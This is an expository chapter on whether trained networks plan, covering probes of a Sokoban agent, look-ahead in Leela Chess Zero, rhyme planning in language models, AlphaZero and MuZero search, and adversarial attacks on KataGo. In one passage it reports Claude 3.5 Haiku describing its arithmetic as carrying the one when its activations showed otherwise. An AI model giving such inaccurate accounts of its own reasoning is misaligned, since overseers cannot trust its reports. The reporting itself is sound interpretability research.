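The bandit result is harder to extend to problems that lack a simple decision rule than to problems that are just larger. With ten arms instead of two, each paying 0 or 1, a 20-pull game has about 69 billion possible combinations of counts. But the table of Gittins indices still has 210 entries if the arms share a prior, and a network could closely approximate the optimal policy by learning that table and comparing the arms' indices. Another reviewer of the Mikulik and colleagues paper pointed out that chess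 and Go have no similarly simple way to get from a summary of the situation to the right move. Programs for those games look ahead, and the recurrent networks in this experiment had no way to do so.

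## Signs of look-ahead inside trained networks

A network that runs no search program could still look ahead within its own computation. Reward alone can't show whether it does, because a heuristic may score as well as a planner. Researchers therefore look for plans in a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. They have found plans of some kind in a puzzle-playing agent, a chess network and several language models.

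### What counts as evidence of a plan

The basic tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the move an agent will make ten steps later, the activations contain information about that move, but this doesn't show that the network planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) give the example of a language model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output well in advance, although the task requires no planning. Deterministic games raise a similar problem, because the current position and the agent's policy together determine every later move. A powerful enough probe could compute those moves from activations that only described the board.

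Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for three signs of planning in a game-playing agent. A simple probe should recover the agent's future moves from its activations. The decoded plan should form before the agent acts on it and improve as the agent computes. Editing the plan should change the agent's behavior to match. The editing test matters most, because a network can carry information it never uses.

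### An agent that solves puzzles without a built-in planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets among walls on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, trained a recurrent network on reward, with no search procedure and no model of the game. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, and each square has its own set of numbers. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers each run three times before every move.

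The Sokoban agent solved more levels when it could process the opening position several times before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate declined slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels the agent solved only with thinking steps, its typical mistake without them was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

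Bush and colleagues trained an agent of this kind and probed its activations for the direction in which it would next push a box off each square and the direction from which it would next step onto that square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for the square. It had 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle itself, and it did far better than a probe given the same square of the board directly. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations helped very little, so the agent seems to store its plan as directions for individual squares.

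The arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes with a gap. When Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well over those steps. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel bidirectional search, but they base that judgement mainly on inspecting examples.

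The editing test used levels with a short route and a long one. Each edit removed the short route's arrows from the agent's memory and added an arrow towards the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Plan edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits of similar size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
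| A box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

These levels were simple and came from only 25 designs of each type. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested an agent on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 (a measure that penalises both missed moves and false alarms), and it predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations sent the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The agent seemed to resist edits that would have trapped a box. The researchers could redirect the box in at least one direction that didn't obviously trap it 82.5% of the time.

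Their probe for the agent's own steps shows why decoding isn't enough. It had a respectable F1 score of 72.3, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more generous count. The agent's steps mostly follow from the plan for the boxes, so editing the steps separately has little effect while the agent is pushing a box. In the levels Bush and colleagues used, the agent walked the edited routes without pushing a box, which probably explains their much higher success rate.

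The agent also gives itself more time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 in reward with every step. At the start of these circles, the box probe's F1 score was 51, compared with 68 at similar moments elsewhere, and the plan then improved about 60% faster per step than usual. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. A four-step circle loses 0.4 in reward, and it makes up for that loss if it raises the chance of solving the level by four percentage points, counting only the bonus of 10 for finishing.

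### How the plan forms and where it fails

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the procedure to particular weights. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold the plan. A high value on one square of a "box right" channel, for example, means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Stopping these 59 channels from carrying information between steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

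The plan starts as short segments next to the boxes and targets. Weights connecting neighbouring squares then extend each segment, in a straight line if possible and otherwise around a corner. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path. This erases the path and leaves room for an alternative. If two routes leave the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

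To test the erasing mechanism, the researchers made the negative values positive. Doing this in channels that store moves far in the future prevented the plan from retreating in 85% of cases. In one level, the network then planned to push a box straight through a wall. Four networks they trained separately had similar channels and weights.

These weights, which came from training on reward alone, form part of a world model, since they encode where a push leads and what a wall prevents. But the network doesn't choose between routes as a planner would. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent gave each plan a value and took the best. The later work did find competing routes, but a route's strength doesn't reflect its length, even though each step lowers the agent's reward. The agent usually takes the shortest route only because segments grow at a limited speed, so the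 shortest route tends to connect first. When the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one.

On boards much larger than those in training, the values also weaken with distance, and a route stops growing after 10 to 15 squares. The network solved zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on anything larger, however many thinking steps it had. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 extended its range to 25 by 25, so the network had the right procedure but its signal was too weak. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan it chooses, for reasons that remain unexplained and are unrelated to the best solution.

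### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban has no opponent, and this network's memory happens to suit a game on a grid. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of network, the one used by the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They selected puzzles that the network solved and that had one clearly best line of play, which was hard to find without considering later moves.

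Their main method was activation patching, which replaces the activations at one place in a network with those from another input and measures how the output changes. Patching had unusually large effects at the squares pieces would move to later in the line, so information about future moves helped determine the present one. Because of how the puzzles were chosen, the results show that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it relies on doing so. Jenner and colleagues also followed only a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several.

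Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How much it does so depends strongly on the position.

The network can find a good line and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move is left with only a small probability, to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors override it. If so, look-ahead is one influence on Leela's choice, and a preference for moves that usually work can outweigh it. In expectimax, by contrast, the values from the tree alone determine the action.

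### Preparing a rhyme

Language models are a stranger case, because their actions are words and their original training rewards only prediction. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, writes rhyming couplets. They decomposed its activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

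When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model shifted towards "habit" and also changed the words before it, turning a comparison with a starving animal into a statement about hunger. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the matching word in 70% of cases. These results meet the editing test and show that the plan affects the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

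Results from newer, openly available models are more mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. The researchers replaced all the activations there with those from a first line that had a different rhyme. The second line switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% of the time in the other 13 models. Most of those 13 changed their rhyme only when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. A model that did no planning and only used that word when producing the rhyme would behave the same way.

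This complicates the broader claim by Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, that implicit planning is universal among the 23 models they tested, which had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They could redirect the rhyme in every model, but in most only by editing the last word of the first line. Their better evidence comes from deleting the first line and the final rhyming word, then asking the model to complete what was left. If the second line had led up to a rhyme in "-ight", for example with "bathed in golden", the model should still tend to add "light". All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line's wording did prepare for it.

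Hanna and Ameisen found less preparation in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their edit redirected the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But with the same edit applied, a model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the old line's wording as after the new wording, so the new wording hadn't clearly made the rhyme easier. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the edit in place, which could hide a modest effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving only the wording to suggest a rhyme, and this difference may explain some of the disagreement.

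The clearest planning in the Qwen models covers very short distances. When completing a sentence about someone who handles financial records, the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a". Suppressing those features makes "an" less likely. In couplets, a few features prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on prediction does little to make a model plan further. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output would remove this correction. Planning also increased with model size in their experiments, so results from models this small may understate how much today's largest models plan.

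### Plans or many local rules?

A sceptic could argue that a trained network contains many local rules, each suited to a familiar situation, and that the apparent plans in all these results are several rules acting together. The Othello model that relied on heuristics instead of the board state fits this view.

Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another acted as a lookup table, matching a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which isn't what its activations showed.

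The planning results also suggest that networks use separate mechanisms for different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen describe the abilities of the Qwen models as piecemeal, with one mechanism for choosing "an" and another for finding a rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma-2-9B that carry information about rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions.

Local rules can add up to planning. Each rule in the Sokoban network either extends a route by one square or erases it at a wall. The network applies these rules repeatedly across the board, which lets it find routes through arrangements of walls it has never encountered. A lookup table can apply in different contexts too. Claude's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to predict the end of a time interval in a table of astronomical measurements.

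Unfamiliar problems can help distinguish the two views, because rules that only recognise common situations should fail on them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the Sokoban agent's fixed-size output stage with probes so that it could play on boards of any size. It solved 221 of 486 test levels (45%) on boards within the original size, and 64 of 484 (13%) on boards that were larger in both dimensions. The decline may be because the larger levels are harder or because the probes were an imperfect replacement. Still, a network that had only memorised responses to familiar boards would be unlikely to solve 64 of the larger ones. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent immediately revising its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, as a planner should.

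### How these plans differ from expectimax

The Sokoban agent looks much further ahead than an exhaustive search could. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of 50 moves. The agent avoids most of this work by storing its plan as a map and extending many routes at once, which suits a game where the result of a push depends only on nearby squares. Leela looks less far ahead, but with about 30 legal moves in each position, a complete tree would still be far too large, at roughly 22 billion sequences of seven moves. If Leela considers several lines, as Cruz's evidence suggests, they are a small selection from that tree. Expectimax would compare every sequence by total reward, whereas the Sokoban agent keeps whichever route becomes strongest.

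None of these results shows a network averaging over chance outcomes. In Sokoban a push always has the same effect, so expectimax only has to take maxima. Chess has an opponent but no chance events. Suppose Sokoban had two routes, the shorter of which included a square where a box had a 10% chance of slipping and ruining the puzzle, while the safe route took six more steps. The extra steps would reduce the reward by 0.6, but the risk of losing the bonus would reduce the expected reward by at least 1.0, so expectimax would take the longer route. A network that keeps whichever route connects first would usually take the shorter one. Training with slippery squares might produce a different procedure, but the one Taufeeque and colleagues describe doesn't weigh a route by its probability of success.

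Moves in these tasks also have no value of information, because the whole board is already visible. When the agent moves in circles, it gives up reward to choose better later, as it would when gathering information, but it gains only time to compute.

An agent can do well in Sokoban by following one plan and replacing it whenever something unexpected happens. That isn't enough on the two-armed machine, because a fixed plan doesn't include the player's response to the first result.

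If part of the Sokoban board were hidden, researchers could look inside a network for plans that include responses to what the agent might see. Suppose a wall is equally likely to block either one of two corridors, and the agent can find out which by walking two steps to a corner and two steps back. The detour reduces its reward by 0.4, while pushing a box into the wrong corridor loses the bonus of 10. An expectimax planner would look first. If a trained agent did too, researchers could check whether its plan already included the detour before it set off, and whether the plan had a different route for each possible wall position.

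## Game-playing systems that combine a network with tree search

Engineers can also attach a hand-written search program to a learned predictor, instead of relying on the network to learn to look ahead. The strongest chess and Go programs work this way. Researchers can test planning directly in these systems by switching the search off or giving it more time and measuring how much the play changes.

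### An agent built from both halves of AIXI

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that approximates AIXI. Its predictor treats experience as a string of bits and mixes over small decision trees, each of which predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree with a longer description has a smaller prior weight, as a longer program does in Solomonoff's mixture. For example, a tree with three leaves typically takes five bits to describe, so its weight is 1/32. The number of possible trees is enormous, but Context Tree Weighting computes the exact mixture in time proportional to the maximum depth.

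The planner samples between 250 and 25,000 simulated futures before each action, depending on the task. It favors actions that earned the most reward in earlier samples, with a bonus for rarely sampled actions. Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks whose rules it had to learn. They included mazes where the agent could observe little of its surroundings, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and a three-card version of poker. With enough experience and search, the agent approached the best possible score on all eight tasks for which the optimum is known.

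The researchers then replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which simulates taking each action and then acting at random. It did about as well on six of those eight tasks. One of the six, called Tiger, seems to require gathering information. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides a pot of gold. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, -100 for opening the door with the tiger, and -1 for listening, which gives the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time.

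The simpler planner succeeds at Tiger because greedy choices are enough. Opening a door loses 45 on average before the agent has listened, loses 6.5 after one report, and earns 6.7 after two reports that agree. An agent that only compares these averages with the penalty for listening will listen until one door has two more reports than the other, which is also the best rule for repeated play. In a harder version, the agent has to sit to listen and stand to open a door, so standing up is useful only because it lets the agent open a door next. The tree search averaged 3.97 per step in this version, while the simpler planner averaged −0.97, almost exactly what an agent would earn by listening forever.

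The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about 10<sup>60</sup> states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings and whatever was in a straight line from it. The agent scored higher with more experience and more search. It learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

Veness and colleagues had the agent act at random much of the time while it was learning, rather than leave all the exploration to the planner. They found that letting the search consider what actions would reveal about the rules took too much computation, except with unrealistically short horizons. On Tiger, 99% of the agent's actions were random at first, and this share fell slowly. The experiments therefore show that sampled tree search can plan well with a learned mixture, but they barely test whether it can choose actions in order to learn.

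### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi with a neural network and a tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's outcome (the value). The search runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, adds that position to the tree, and evaluates it with the network. It then uses the value to update the average for every move on the path. MC-AIXI-CTW evaluates new positions by simulating random play up to its horizon, whereas AlphaZero uses its network.

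At each position s on the way down, the simulation follows the move a with the highest total of value and exploration bonus:

$$\arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a)+c\,P(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right]$$

Q is the average value of earlier simulations that took the move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the probability that the network's policy gave the move. In MuZero, a successor that inherited most of AlphaZero's search, c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of simulations (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*).

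Suppose a position has three legal moves, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After 16 simulations, the search might have these figures:

| Move | Policy P | Visits N | Value Q | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The next simulation follows B. If it ends in a position worth 0.25, B's average drops to 0.50 and its total to 0.72, so the simulation after that follows A.

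In training, the network learns to predict the share of visits each move received and the result of the game from each position. In the example, B's target would be 6/17, or 35%, up from the network's original 30%. The improved network then guides the next search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's top-ranked move add little new information to this cycle.

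AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, whereas MuZero uses a learned model. Training requires this model to predict rewards, values and policies after a series of imagined moves, but not what the board or screen will look like.

### What the search finds with unlimited time

With unlimited simulations and the true rules, AlphaZero's search finds the best move. A move's bonus grows while the search visits other moves, so the search keeps returning to every move with a non-zero probability. A worse move's share of the visits approaches zero, and the averages approach the values under best play by both sides. In a finite game, the tree eventually reaches the end of every line, and the network's errors no longer affect the search's choice. Veness and colleagues give a similar guarantee for their planner, whose tree converges to the full expectimax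 tree up to its horizon.

No search of chess or Go comes close to this limit, so the policy effectively prunes the tree. Suppose the only winning move has a policy probability of 0.001, another move looks good with a value of 0.60, and untried moves start with a value of 0. With MuZero's constants, the search would first try the winning move after about 55,000 simulations, so a search with a few thousand simulations would miss it. The planner in MC-AIXI-CTW avoids this by trying every action once before repeating any, but in a game like Go it would spend most of its time on bad moves.

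### Removing the search from MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched the search on and off at different stages of MuZero's training and play. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and controlling simulated bodies. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

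| What the full search was used for | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (one step of look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Search during training added about 44 points, and search at test time added about 10. Only Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search at test time. Training didn't usually need deep search, and trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

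More search at test time sometimes made play worse. With 625 simulations per action, the median score was 4.7 points lower than usual, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. But replacing the model with an exact simulator improved the median by only about 2 points, so the model wasn't the only thing limiting performance.

He et al. found a larger benefit from search in three simpler tasks, where MuZero did substantially better with search than without it throughout training. They caution that some of the gain may come from the value network, which evaluates positions at the edge of the tree, rather than from the learned model.

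### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can learn to reproduce the results of search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 15.3 billion examples to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the network evaluates each legal move and picks the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

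The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The ratings below come from a separate tournament among programs, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
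| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, although each puzzle required a sequence of correct moves. Few of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it couldn't have memorised them. But it was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish whose evaluations it was trained on.

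The transformer judges one position at a time and receives only the current board, so it can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition. In a winning position, it may also rate several moves as nearly certain wins and switch between them without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move when all of the top five had an estimated winning chance above 99%, so their "searchless" player used some search to convert its wins.

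The transformer's Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable.

More recent networks also play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network as grandmaster level on its policy alone. In the paper's own match, the network won five games against a human rated above 2100, which is weak evidence of grandmaster strength because grandmasters are much stronger than that.

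### Search around a language model and inside one

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of chess and three other board games. In chess, it can list the legal moves, estimate the value of each, and write out the position that follows. A separate program can therefore use the model's output to run an AlphaZero-style search without a game engine. The model rarely makes mistakes about the rules, and even on random boards unlike anything in normal play, it updated the position correctly 99.6% of the time.

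| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 points to the system's chess rating. Schultz and colleagues estimated the ratings from games against Stockfish at various strengths, and they warn that their system would be too slow to play at the speed for which Stockfish's ratings are valid. The search also improved play in Connect Four and Hex.

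They also trained the model to search by itself, using text that contained small search trees with Stockfish's evaluations. The model could then evaluate a position, follow its most promising moves, evaluate the results and carry the best values back to the start, all in a single piece of text. It produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better with larger trees. In one example, the model initially favoured the wrong move but found the only winning move after following three lines one step further.

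The model learned this search procedure by imitating trees that a strong engine had labelled. Schultz and colleagues note that most tasks have no such engine and that it is still unclear how to design a good value function for general conversation.

### Does the strength come from search at play or in training?

Even when search is turned off during play, it has already influenced the network through training. Leela's network learned from Leela's own searches, and the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's. The MuZero variant with one step of look-ahead comes closest to a player without that influence, and it scored less than half as well as the full system. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, attributes much of the strength of such systems to the quality of their networks, but that quality comes largely from search.

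Search during play matters a lot when opponents can exploit small errors. With 400 simulations, Leela was 440 points stronger than its value network alone, giving it an expected score of about 93% in a match between them. The top chess engines still search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had a rating of 3652 in April 2026 and Leela 3444, on a scale that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. In most of the tasks Hamrick and colleagues used, however, a trained policy already collected most of the reward, so search could add little. They suspect that many popular test environments don't require much reasoning.

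A network without search also depends more on what its training covered. Schultz and colleagues compared their model, without search, with Ruoss and colleagues' searchless player. In ordinary chess the two were almost equal, at 1367 and 1370 on an internal scale. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces in the starting position, their model was 70 points stronger. They suggest that its training on Chess960 may explain the gap. The rules for moving the pieces are nearly the same in both games, so a planner with unlimited computation would need no extra training.

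### When the learned parts mislead the search

Search doesn't automatically correct a network's mistakes, because it uses the network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Jinke He and colleagues measured how accurately MuZero's model predicts the reward from different policies, and found that the error grew as the policies diverged from the behaviour that produced the training data. The model was therefore least reliable for evaluating unfamiliar behaviour, which a planner has to consider to improve on what it already does.

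MuZero copes with its model's errors because its policy keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. This also limits how much the search can improve on the policy. He et al. speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by supporting planning in the usual sense.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search at test time with breadth-first search, which examines all actions evenly and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used an exact simulator. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead at all five actions and picking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy alone. The value network had learned from positions that the policy tends to reach, so its estimates for other positions contained large errors. Without the policy to guide it,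 the search chose actions that the network had overvalued.

Some small games have been solved exactly, so a program's moves can be compared with optimal play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take bites from a rectangular bar and whoever eats the last square loses. The programs played well but didn't consistently choose optimal moves. An error in the network affects the search, which produces the next training targets, so training can preserve the error. Adding another training signal brought play much closer to optimal, especially in Chomp, which suggests that the usual signal from search was part of the problem.

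### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program trained the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They let this adversary's search use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

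The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

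It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Searching further helps only if the simulations reach positions that the network judges correctly. If KataGo searched just three moves at each turn, 10 million simulations would cover every line to a depth of about 15 moves, so the search can fail to correct a misjudgement that lasts longer than that.

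One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the method by studying the games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions containing such rings. The new networks beat the original adversary almost every time, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against one of the new networks at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly, training new adversaries against each one.

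| Defence | Simulations per move | Games the new adversary won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used rings and differed only in ways a human would find minor. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which the December 2023 network needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations but was less effective against deeper search. The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096.

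### Are the losing positions too unusual to matter?

One reply is that these positions almost never occur in ordinary play. KataGo trains against itself, and neither side has a reason to build the rings that the adversary builds. A program with limited computation should concentrate it on likely positions, and misjudging rings barely affects KataGo's average results against normal opponents. No program can play Go perfectly, so KataGo was bound to misplay some positions.

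But an opponent partly decides which positions occur in a game. Positions that were rare in training became common once someone had a reason to create them, and a person could do so without a computer. These positions aren't inherently difficult, since Wang and colleagues found that amateurs handle them easily.

The failures are also informative about planning because KataGo has the exact rules of Go. It always knows where the stones will be after a sequence of moves, whereas a learned model like MuZero's might be wrong about an unfamiliar position. The error lies in how KataGo's network evaluates those positions. A full look-ahead would correct it, but KataGo's partial look-ahead often doesn't. Reducing the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72% took about 2,400 times as many simulations. KataGo's strength therefore depends heavily on learned heuristics, which work extremely well in the situations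 its training covered.

### Chess and Go don't test the value of information

In chess and Go, as in Sokoban, the whole board is visible, so moves have no value of information except for what they might reveal about the opponent's habits. AlphaZero's exploration bonus guides which imagined moves the search examines, and examining them takes computation but doesn't require giving up any reward. An agent could therefore explore very well inside its search tree and still never give up a reward in the world to learn something.

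One way to extend such a search to hidden information is to guess the hidden facts many times, search each version as if everything were visible, and average the results. On the two-armed machine, this means sampling possible success rates for B and planning as if each were known. With two pulls, the search would value A first at 0.55 + 0.651 and B first at 0.50 + 0.651, so it would choose A, like a greedy player. The second term is the same in both sums because the agent in each sampled world already knows which arm is better for the second pull. The search therefore leaves out the value of learning about B by trying it.

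*MAPLE* (2026) describes an earlier extension of AlphaZero that averages the recommended moves from different sampled worlds instead of their values. The same problem remains in the two-pull game. B is the better arm in only 45% of the sampled worlds, so most recommendations would still favour A.

Belief-based search avoids this mistake by updating the probabilities of the hidden facts after each imagined observation, as expectimax does when it correctly starts with B.

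Poker is harder because what a player learns from a bet depends on how the opponent bets with different cards. If the opponent bets only with strong hands, a bet reveals that the hand is strong, and a good player folds. So the opponent should sometimes bluff, and how often depends on how the player responds. The search has to compute both players' strategies together, including what each would have done with cards they don't hold.

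Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method used for poker, repeatedly plays out the game and makes an action more likely if it would have earned more than the current strategy. It treats situations that look the same to a player as one, so the strategy can't depend on cards the player hasn't seen. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Wang and colleagues note that this method has beaten professional poker players but is hard to scale to games with very many states.

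MC-AIXI-CTW also learned to play three-card poker about as well as possible, earning roughly 0.06 chips per round when the optimum was 1/18 (about 0.056). But its opponent followed a fixed strategy, so the agent could treat the opponent's behaviour as part of the environment.

### Tree search over written reasoning

Several research groups have applied AlphaZero-style search to the reasoning of language models. Each point in the tree is the text so far, and each branch adds another piece of reasoning or a request to a tool such as a calculator. The results have been less impressive than in board games. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with tree search often does only slightly better than simpler methods, which sample several complete answers and reinforce the better ones.

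They blame part of this on how the search counts visits. The search gives an exploration bonus to branches it has rarely tried, but a language model can word the same idea in many ways, and each wording counts as a new branch. In one of their examples, the search had tried a solution by substitution eight times. Two other branches had one visit each. One reworded the same substitution, and the other used a different method. An ordinary search gives both of these branches the same bonus, nearly three times that of the first branch, although the reworded one repeats work already done.

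One method estimates how familiar an idea is from the language model's internal activations. Each time a pattern of activations occurs, the method pairs it with a new list of random +1s and −1s, and a small added network learns to predict the list from the pattern. If a pattern has occurred n times, the best prediction is the average of its n lists, and the mean square of that average is about 1/n. A smaller prediction therefore indicates that the pattern has occurred more often. Similar patterns produce similar predictions, so different wordings of one idea can share a count.

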